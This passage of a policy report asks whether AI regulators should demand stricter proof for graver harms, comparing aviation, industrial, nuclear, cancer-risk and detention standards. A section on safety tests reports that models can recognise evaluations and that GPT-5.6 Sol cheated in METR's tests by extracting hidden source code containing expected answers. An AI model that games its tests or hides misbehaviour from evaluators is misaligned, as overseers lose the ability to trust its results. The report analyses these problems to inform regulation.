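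How the stakes are measured matters even more for the two systems with different limits. If the stakes are the worst consequence, the system that could kill 10,000 people needs more confidence than the one that could kill 100, even though its limit is 100 times lower. But Hill presents the worst consequence as one reasonable measure among others. If the stakes are the expected deaths at the limit, they are 0.01 deaths a year for both systems, and both need the same confidence. Hill's maxim therefore supports the regulator who asks for 90% and 99% confidence only if the stakes are the size of the accident, regardless of how rare the limit already requires it to be.

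### Is dislike of unknown odds a mistake?

Hill relies on the view that it can be reasonable to prefer known odds. In one of his examples, a doctor has two patients, each with a two-thirds chance of having a disease that needs invasive treatment. The tests agree for one patient and conflict for the other. Hill thinks the doctor may reasonably be more cautious with the second. But when tests conflict, another test may well settle the matter, which gives even a doctor with no preference for known odds a reason to wait. If no further test were possible and the doctor had to decide today, the case for treating the two patients differently would be much weaker.

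Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, argue that ambiguity aversion is a distortion that policy should not copy. In their survey, 4,462 Americans were willing to pay an average of $157 a year to remove one uncertain hazard, traces of prescription drugs, from their drinking water. At $10 million per life, that payment would make sense if the drugs killed about 1.6 in 100,000 people a year, or some 5,100 people across the United States, about as many as die from all workplace injuries. Yet the doses in the water are typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose with a medical effect.

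The comparison exaggerates the mistake, because the question mentioned serious health risks and people may also pay to avoid illness. Answers about two other hazards isolate the effect of uncertainty better. For a chemical in plastic bottles, people who believed it affected them would pay $205, those who believed it didn't would pay $60, and those who weren't sure would pay $174. If being unsure means seeing roughly an even chance, we would expect the unsure group to pay about $133, halfway between the other two. For a weed killer, the figures were $229, $83 and $168, and the halfway point is $156. So uncertainty seems to have added something for the first hazard and little for the second, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

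Viscusi and colleagues also show that unknown odds can be better than known ones when a choice is repeated. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who tries the unknown option first, stays with it after a success and switches to the known one after a failure can expect about 1.08 successes in two rounds, compared with 1 from choosing the known option twice.

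The advantage remains even if the first failure ends the game, so the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once. If its yearly probability is known to be 1%, the chance of getting through 50 years is about 61%. If the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the average is the same but the chance of getting through is about 68%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no danger. The difference is negligible for limits near one in a million a year, but the example shows that uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely.

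They do allow an exception for irreversible projects. In Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 model, it can be sensible to build less than the average forecast justifies, because people can build more later but can't restore what they have destroyed. MacGillivray also concedes that when models have large gaps, simple rules based on the worst case may be useful if regulating too little would probably do far more harm than regulating too much, as with tsunami warnings.

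### Which grounds depend on severity

The grounds differ in whether they respond to how bad the harm is, to how unreliable the estimate is, or to both.

| Ground | What raises the required evidence | Effect once the limit allows for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive risk | The cost of a mistake | None if mistakes shrink with the limit, and otherwise about what the mean rule already requires |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule | Unreliability | More caution about weak estimates at any severity |
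| Weirich's account | Unreliability, for people who dislike it | Depends on whose dislike counts |
| Hill's rule | Severity and unreliability together | More confidence for larger accidents when evidence is weak |
| Irreversibility | Lasting harm, when waiting would bring information | A reason to delay approval |

Only Hill's rule supports requiring 99% confidence for the deadlier system and 90% for the other when the evidence is equally good and a mistake would do the same harm on average. A regulator who relies on it has to defend measuring the stakes by the size of the accident. The other grounds all require showing something more about the deadlier system, such as that its estimate is less reliable or that approving it would be harder to undo.

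## Are estimates of grave AI harms less reliable than estimates of lesser ones?

A regulator who asks for 99% confidence for the deadlier system and 90% for the other may do so because estimates of very grave harms are less reliable, rather than because of the number of deaths. If so, the stricter proof is a response to weak evidence. It only appears to count severity a second time because weak evidence and grave harms tend to occur together.

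Weak evidence doesn't automatically justify a higher standard of proof. Suppose a regulator requires 90% confidence that each of two AI systems meets its risk limit. If the evidence about the deadlier system is poor, a careful assessor won't be 90% confident that it meets its limit, so it will fail under the existing standard. Raising the standard makes sense if assessors don't realise how poor their evidence is. If the claims about catastrophes that they hold with 99% confidence are true only 90% of the time, a regulator who wants 90% reliability has to require 99% confidence.

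### Harms with no record

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents of misuse and crime, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. The evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

People can correct a mistaken estimate of harm when they have a record of incidents to check it against. Someone who badly underestimates next year's fraud losses can find out a year later. But if they put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion a year when the true figure is one in a million, they will almost certainly never find out, because even at the higher figure the chance of seeing it within 50 years is only 0.005%. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm instead. That helps when the catastrophe is a larger version of something that already happens, such as a cyberattack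 on many hospitals rather than one, but it helps less when the catastrophe would come about in a way that nobody has seen at any scale.

Engineers in other industries can partly make up for a missing record with knowledge of the design. For example, they can calculate what load a new bridge will carry from the properties of its parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI developers can't do the same. Training adjusts billions or trillions of internal values to fit data, so developers have no blueprint to predict the system's behavior from. Observing the system in the laboratory is also unlikely to show how it will behave elsewhere, with different users or alongside other AI systems.

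### Long chains of events

A catastrophe may also require many steps to succeed in sequence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological attack as six stages, from planning to evading detection. The attack's probability of success is the product of six probabilities, each assuming success at the earlier stages.

As in Finkel's calculations, the error in such a product grows with the number of probabilities multiplied. If each probability could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, a product of six could be wrong by a factor of about 15, compared with about 7 for a product of three. If the same experts are too optimistic at every stage, the errors don't cancel, and the product of six could be 729 times too low.

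The structure of the model can be wrong too. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage. If each of three routes has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

However, estimates of lesser harms can also depend on long chains of estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models ransomware attacks on small companies using ten quantities that experts estimate. Unlike catastrophes, ransomware attacks are common, so analysts can compare the model's total with what companies actually lose.

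### What developers gain from low estimates

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company can then adjust only its estimate, which is easy to do when the estimate is uncertain and subjective.

This incentive also exists for minor harms, but it probably distorts estimates of catastrophes more, because there will be no record of incidents to show that a figure is too low. A stricter limit also means that a company has to lower its estimate further, either by making the system safer or by finding reasons to justify a lower figure.

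Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators either check companies' estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also have a different assessor estimate each stage of a biological attack. An assessor who sees only one stage has less opportunity to steer the total towards a particular answer.

Outside assessors still depend on developers for access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve what METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

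### Tests that models can recognise or exploit

A safety test is useful only if a system behaves in the test much as it will in use. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability in six models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For all six, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same work describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. The model had remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

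A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 openly available models and found that different measures of awareness were largely unrelated. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise tests in other ways.

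Cheating complicated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating.

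| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% statistical confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had reported a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with nearly 900 times for GPT-5.6 Sol when METR left out the model's cheating.

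METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

METR also found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. From the test alone, METR couldn't know whether a model with a clean result was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

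Evaluation awareness and cheating can spoil tests for small harms too. But if a model writes faulty code or gives bad advice, users will discover it after release. If the fear is that a model will behave well until it has a chance to do enormous damage, good behaviour in ordinary use is much weaker evidence of safety.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of grave AI harm vary widely, which suggests that the evidence settles little. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

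*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The figure is 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and about 10 to 25% for the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of near or total human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of it. We can't decide whom to believe from forecasting records, because superforecasters earned theirs on questions that were settled within a few years. Metaculus users also have little to lose by predicting survival, since nobody could score their forecasts after an extinction.

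Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in knowledge rather than in the evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The questions also differ, since Metaculus, for example, asks about the period to 2100, while the 2023 survey set no date.

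Agreement among estimates wouldn't prove that they are reliable either. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys. An assessor who took the narrow range as a sign of good evidence would be counting the same few sources many times.

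### Are lesser harms measured any better?

Cybercrime happens every day, but its total cost is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on victim surveys in Britain and the United States and on security spending. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

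Murray and colleagues say the record is so poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and figures more than a year old may be out of date. Their study also shows how much expert judgement can vary on a familiar crime. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, discussed their estimates in an online workshop and then revised them. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline.

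We might expect experts to give wider ranges when their estimates are far from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which would be 1 if the ranges widened exactly in step with the distance from the group. It averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts were therefore probably too sure of themselves, although the group as a whole could also be wrong. This supports the worry that assessors don't notice how poor their evidence is, but the estimates were about ransomware rather than a catastrophe.

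Murray and colleagues then had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

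In nearly all of the nine cybercrime models, uncertainty grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The type of crime stayed the same, so the likely reason is that the experts had to imagine abilities that no AI yet had. This suggests that estimates become unreliable when the situation is new, whether or not the harm is grave. Analysts estimating the risk of a serious nuclear accident can draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation, while those estimating the risk of a new kind of AI fraud, which may do less damage, at first have no record to use.

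Still, estimates of the worst AI harms are among the least reliable. When Anterola and colleagues applied their cybercrime method to biological attacks, they found too little evidence to give any number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information. There is no agreed test of how much AI helps with the later physical stages of an attack, which could matter most.

A poor estimate can also be good enough for a decision. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion. Their figure scales with the estimated cost of all cybercrime, so at the bottom of that estimate's interval it would be about $14 billion, still far above the reference level. For access restricted to vetted users, the central estimate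 is below the reference level, but the top of the interval may not be. Better evidence could therefore change only the decision about restricted access.

These figures depend on the authors' assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and they leave out the help AI gives defenders. The comparison also sets a yearly total against a threshold that California law applies to a single incident. But it shows why a regulator should ask both how uncertain an estimate is and how wrong it would have to be to change the verdict.

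### What passing a test tells a regulator

Suppose 10% of the systems that developers submit for approval have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and the rest have almost no chance of causing one. A test passes 95% of the safe systems and 5% of the dangerous ones. Of 10,000 systems submitted, 8,550 of the 9,000 safe ones pass, and so do 50 of the 1,000 dangerous ones.

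About 0.6% of the systems that pass are therefore dangerous. A regulator who knows only that a system has passed should estimate its mean risk at 0.6% of 1 in 1,000, or about 6 in a million a year. The limit for an accident that kills 10,000 people is 1 in a million, so the regulator should refuse the system. Under a rule that required 99% confidence, the regulator would approve it, because the chance that it meets the limit is 99.4%.

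Now suppose every system that passes must take a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. On average, only 2.5 dangerous systems pass both tests, along with about 8,120 safe ones. The mean risk of a system that passes both is about 0.3 in a million, so the regulator can approve it. The regulator didn't need a separate confidence rule to demand the extra evidence. The drawback is that the second test rejects about 430 more safe systems.

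The same calculation can include doubt about the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous systems can recognise tests of this kind and always pass them. The table shows how this changes the result, and what happens if developers may resubmit a failed system for up to ten attempts in total, each with the same chance of passing.

| Evidence | Share of approved systems that are dangerous | Mean risk per year |
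|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 100 in a million |
| One test | 0.6% | 6 in a million |
| Two independent tests | 0.03% | 0.3 in a million |
| One test, with a 10% chance that dangerous systems always pass | 1.7% | 17 in a million |
| Two tests, with the same 10% chance | 1.2% | 12 in a million |
| One test, with up to ten attempts | 4.3% | 43 in a million |

The second test helps little if a dangerous system might recognise both. To bring the mean below the limit with two tests, the regulator would have to cut the 10% doubt to below 0.6%. Evidence of a different kind, such as records from real use or safeguards that limit the damage a dangerous system can do, would help more than a third similar test. Allowing ten attempts raises the mean about sevenfold, so a regulator also needs to know how many times a system failed before it passed.

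As Kaivanto and Steel warned, the result also depends on the base rate. If 1% of the submitted systems were dangerous, instead of 10%, one test would bring the mean to about 0.5 in a million, and the regulator could approve. For frontier AI, nobody knows the base rate, so the regulator has to estimate it, and a developer would benefit from a low estimate.

If the same accident would kill 100 people, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million. An untested system would be at that limit, and a system that passed one test would be far below it, even with the 10% doubt. As in the worst-case calculation, the deadlier system's lower limit is enough by itself to make the regulator ask for better evidence about that system.

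## Where have other fields let severity count in both places?

In several older industries, a more severe potential harm means both a lower limit on risk and a stricter standard of proof. Whether this counts severity twice depends on what each requirement applies to.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, amended its rule on the systems of large aircraft with *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way for manufacturers to comply. Under this method, as the effects of a failure get worse, its permitted probability falls and the usual evidence becomes more detailed.

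| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 | A check of the design and installation |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | Service record, or a qualitative assessment |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |
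| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |

Each step down the table makes the permitted probability 100 times lower, but greater severity beyond the last step does not lower it further. A failure that would kill everyone on a 400-seat aircraft has the same limit as one that would kill everyone on a 40-seat aircraft.

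British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, from accident rates rather than from a judgement about how bad a crash is. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gave 1 in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, or one in a billion each. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe in service.

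The calculation covers parts that break, but not mistakes in the design. Suppose an aircraft has two identical flight computers, each of which breaks down once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if both run the same faulty program, and a rare situation triggers the fault once in 10 million hours, they will fail together without any part breaking. The true frequency is 100 times the limit.

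For mistakes of this kind, the FAA relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The worse the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, similarly sets the assurance level for software by its worst credible failure, and developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

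The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" causes of failure. It says that calculating the probability of errors by crews or maintenance staff is not yet feasible. On design errors, it says only that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide by the software-testing company Rapita Systems, says the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

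European regulators had trouble describing how the permitted probability of a failure relates to the required confidence in the development process. *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) contains the European Aviation Safety Agency's replies to comments on a proposed change to its guidance. The agency (EASA) wanted to treat both requirements as safety objectives. It argued that for design errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as Level A, the strictest. Airbus objected that assigning such a level is not a safety objective. Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between the level and the probability of a failure, when the level depends on severity. EASA withdrew the proposal because several companies found it controversial.

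Boeing's warning matters because a strict process shows that the developers looked hard for mistakes, but not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Severity isn't counted twice here, because the two requirements deal with different sources of danger, broken parts and design errors. The limit formally covers both, since the FAA's definition of a failure condition includes conditions caused by errors. But the calculation handles only broken parts, and the development process stands in for the risk from design errors, which nobody can calculate. If the process were equally light for every system, undiscovered design errors could easily outweigh the calculated risk of the most severe failures, as they did with the two computers.

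The last column of the table is a harder case because it concerns evidence about the calculated probability itself, but most of the extra work follows from the lower limit. Suppose similar equipment has flown a million hours without a certain failure. If the failure happened once in 100,000 hours, we would expect ten by now, so a clean record is good evidence that a major failure meets its limit. If it happened once in a billion hours, we would expect 0.001, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a catastrophic failure meets its limit, and only a detailed analysis can support that claim.

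The evidence required also depends on how well engineers understand the system. The FAA may accept their judgement without a calculation, even for a catastrophic failure, if the installation is very simple and conventional. When nobody can validate data that are critical to the result, the FAA expects the manufacturer to add caution to the analysis or the design, or to show that the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. The manufacturer may later use service records to relax that caution.

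The FAA tolerates more error in probability calculations for graver failures, because small probabilities are harder to calculate precisely. A calculated probability may be up to twice the limit for a major failure, and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A regulator that required more confidence for more severe harms would do the opposite. But the FAA doesn't rely on the calculation alone. It allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, apart from a few that engineers agree could not realistically happen. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur.

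### Industrial control

Under IEC 61508, the standard for computer-controlled safety equipment, a higher safety integrity level means both that the equipment must fail less often and that its developers must use more rigorous methods.

Suppose a storage tank would overflow once in ten years without a safety valve, and an overflow would kill 10 people. The example limit for 10 deaths is 1 in 1,000 a year, so the valve may fail at most once in 100 demands, which is SIL 2. If an overflow would kill 100 people, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 a year, and this stricter limit would raise the required level to SIL 3, at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

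A tank that would overflow every year and kill 10 people also needs a SIL 3 valve. The rigour of the methods therefore depends on how much the equipment has to reduce the risk, which depends on both how often the danger arises and how many people it would kill. In aviation, by contrast, the rigour of development depends directly on severity.

Bloomfield and colleagues observe that people seem to expect developers to demonstrate the higher levels with higher confidence. The 1998 edition of the standard they cite doesn't specify how much confidence a level needs. It calls for 70% confidence in both records of past operation and data on hardware failures. Some of its tables have higher figures, including one that treats 95% as low effectiveness and 99.9% as high.

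A higher level needs much more evidence even if the required confidence stays at 70%. The table shows how many independent test demands a system must pass without a failure to show, with a given statistical confidence, that it meets each limit.

| Highest failure probability per demand | Tests for 70% statistical confidence | Tests for 99% statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 120 | 459 |
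| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | 1,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | about 12,000 | about 46,000 |

Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 4 at 70% statistical confidence multiplies the number of tests by 100. Raising the confidence to 99% as well multiplies it again by a little under four. So most of the additional tests come from the lower risk limit, and only the increase in confidence could count severity a second time.

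The standard is inconsistent about software, so it is unclear whether the failure target and the methods apply to the same quantity. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, one part rejects numerical reliability for software, while other parts discuss testing software statistically. The numerical targets also implicitly require a figure for software, since a valve fails if its program does. If the target includes software, rigorous methods are evidence that the equipment meets it; if not, they cover a separate source of failure, as development assurance does in aviation. Either way, severity is counted twice only if the methods are stricter than the target requires.

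However, using recommended methods may be weaker evidence than the standard implies. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if a developer's argument rests only on the process it followed, the assessor should lower the claimed level by at least two, so a system presented as SIL 3 would count as SIL 1 at most. They also suggest giving new equipment a provisional level, based on the initial uncertainty, and raising it after a period of operation. Both proposals would penalise weak evidence regardless of how many people a failure could kill.

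Bloomfield and Rushby describe the graded levels for aircraft software, industrial equipment and cars as a way to save money on items that pose less risk. In their own method, the argument for safety must be logically sound at every level, but developers may relax some thresholds for evidence and rigour when less is at stake. On this view the strict standard is the normal one, and a defender of graded proof has to justify how far the public should let it be relaxed to save money on minor hazards.

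In a 1998 report, a group studying computers in the British nuclear industry proposed another way to decide how much proof is enough. The group included two members of Bloomfield's team. British operators already had to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and the group wanted them also to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that their safety claims were true. Regulators had not adopted the recommendation by 2007.

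The proposal sets no percentage. Developers who applied it like the existing rule for risk would collect evidence until the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Severity would affect how much they collected, because more evidence is usually worth more when a mistake could kill more people. But even for the gravest harm, they would stop when further tests had little chance of revealing anything, which a fixed 99% requirement would not allow.

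### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted mean estimates in its 1986 policy on safety goals and also uses them in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to the design or operation of a licensed plant. Under the guide, an increase in the frequency of core damage counts as very small if it is less than 1 in a million a year. For a large early release of radioactivity, which could kill people nearby before they had time to leave, the threshold is 1 in 10 million a year. The threshold is lower for a release because it is the worse outcome, but the NRC compares the mean estimate with the threshold in both cases.

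The mean includes only the uncertainty that analysts put into their calculation, such as the range of plausible failure rates for a pump. It leaves out the chance that they chose the wrong model or missed a type of accident, which the NRC deals with separately. Analysts have to check whether another reasonable model would change the result, and NRC staff examine an application more closely when its figures are near the guidelines. That scrutiny depends on how easily an error could change the decision, not on the number of deaths.

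The plant must also keep its safety margins and its defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that safety never depends on one. A containment building, for example, can hold back radioactivity from an accident that no analyst foresaw. The calculated risk includes the building's reliability but leaves out unforeseen accidents, so defence in depth adds protection that the numerical limit does not cover. But nobody knows how much of the unforeseen risk it removes, so nobody can say exactly how much stricter the whole set of rules is than the limit.

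Nuclear engineers can also include doubts about an argument in the risk estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2018 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency for a formula that works like Ord and colleagues' formula for particle colliders. If the protection system's failure probability is 1 in 100,000 when a 99% credible argument is correct, and 1 in 100 when it isn't, the overall failure probability is about 1 in 9,000. A regulator who compares that figure with the limit has already accounted for the 1% doubt, and would count it twice by also demanding more than 99% confidence.

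### Cancer risk

In the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals, severity and caution affect the same number. Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks in 1986. Its assessors worked out the amount of a chemical that factories released, the amount people were exposed to, and how much cancer that exposure would cause. At each step they tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk.

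When estimating emissions, the EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that companies would use new dyes for 40 years, although the average dye lasted less than a third as long. To estimate the greatest individual risk, it assumed that someone was born at the most polluted spot, stayed there for life and never went indoors. Each assumption might seem sensibly cautious on its own.

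The step from exposure to cancer left even more room for caution. Most of the evidence came from animals given very high doses, so assessors had to estimate the risk to people at low doses. The EPA converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which made risks estimated from mice about 13 times higher. It also used a 95% upper limit rather than the best-fitting value, which usually doubled or tripled the estimate. Together, the two choices could make the estimate 26 to 39 times higher.

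Such figures are so large because the factors are multiplied together. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. Nobody could tell which combination was right, but under its procedure the EPA would have used the highest value at every step.

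Regulators then compared the estimate with the risk they were willing to accept. If the accepted risk is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 32 times too high, a chemical will pass only if its expected risk is below 1 in 3.2 million. The agency could have set that limit openly, and people could have argued about whether it was worth the cost. Instead, senior officials usually saw only the upper estimate and didn't know how much caution it already contained.

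The reason for the caution determines whether this counts severity twice. The EPA justified this caution by the uncertainty of the science, which is separate from the severity of cancer. But some people also defended high risk estimates on the grounds that cancer is a worse way to die. If regulators both accept less risk from cancer and exaggerate that risk for this reason, they count the dread of cancer twice when they compare the estimated risk with the limit.

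Even as a response to uncertainty, the procedure had a serious fault. Because assessors used the most sensitive animals, testing more species could raise the risk estimate but never lower it. A company that commissioned a study in a fifth species would have better evidence but might face a higher estimate. If assessors had used the mean, new results could have raised or lowered the estimate.

The EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol shows how uneven caution can mislead. The agency estimated that the change would spare 150,000 children potentially dangerous levels of lead in their blood and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. The risk estimates for lead and benzene were not comparable, because assessors had calculated benzene's risk by extrapolating from heavily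 exposed workers to doses more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, they counted only effects documented near the levels people already had in their blood, and their estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

The rule went ahead, partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year. Further analysis also suggested that benzene emissions would fall overall, because leaded petrol had been damaging the catalytic converters that remove pollutants from exhaust. With slightly different numbers, an exaggerated estimate of the cancer risk could have blocked a measure that saved thousands of people from other diseases.

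The EPA replaced its 1986 guidelines in 2005. Its assessors still make protective assumptions where data are missing, including that risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses, but they can depart from the straight line if they have good evidence of how a chemical causes cancer. They also now convert animal doses by body weight to the power of three-quarters. For a mouse, this gives a risk about 7 times higher than conversion by weight alone, compared with 13 times under the old method. A presidential order on federal science in May 2025 went further and told agencies to avoid very unlikely and excessively cautious assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. The order covers how cautious the estimate should be but doesn't set how much cancer risk the public should accept.

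### Preventive detention

Courts that detain people for what they might do also combine a probability with a standard of proof. In Washington State, prosecutors can ask a court to confine someone as a "sexually violent predator" after the person has served a sentence. Among other things, a jury has to find beyond reasonable doubt that the person is more likely than not to commit further sexual violence if released. The jury must therefore be nearly certain that the probability is above 50%.

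Suppose that "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% confidence. One man has a well-established 55% chance of reoffending. Another man's chance depends on which of two diagnoses is right: there is an 80% probability that it is 90% and a 20% probability that it is 10%. His average chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The jury should detain the first man and release the second, although the second is more likely to attack someone. As with the two chemicals, the likelihood of harm depends only on the average.

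The usual defence is that the high standard of proof protects the person facing detention. The state may confine someone who has little more than an even chance of reoffending because sexual violence is so serious, but it must prove that risk to a high standard because losing one's freedom is serious too. These are different harms to different people, whereas a low limit and strict proof for a dangerous chemical protect the same people from the same harm.

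But freedom can still be counted twice. A legislature that chooses a threshold of 50% rather than 10% presumably does so because confining someone who would not have reoffended is a grave wrong. If so, the threshold already reflects the value of freedom, and requiring near-certainty that the threshold is exceeded gives freedom still more weight. A defender could reply that the standard of proof serves other purposes, because it forces the state to investigate properly and gives the person a fair chance to dispute the evidence.

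It is also unclear what the jury is supposed to be certain of. A reactor design has a true accident frequency in the sense that we can imagine running it for a very long time, but a person is released once and either reoffends or doesn't. Experts usually estimate the probability of reoffending from what similar people did after release, and the answer depends on which people they count as similar.

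Suppose 52 of 100 similar people reoffended. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true rate for such people is above 50% is only about 65%. If 5,200 of 10,000 reoffended, it is more than 99.9%. Only the larger study could justify detention, yet the estimate for this man is 52% in both cases. Even the larger study doesn't show that he resembles the average member of the group, which may be the greater doubt.

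In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution requires "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital, a less strict standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. One reason was that psychiatric diagnosis is so fallible that a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. States may still choose the stricter standard, as Washington has, and juries there commit people under it. Those juries may be treating group statistics as stronger evidence than they are, or applying the standard less strictly than its wording suggests.

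## What do AI rules and company frameworks ask for?

The European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models include a safety margin, described in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that follows the Code can widen this margin because its risk estimate is unreliable, and the wording may also let it widen the same margin because the harm would be severe.

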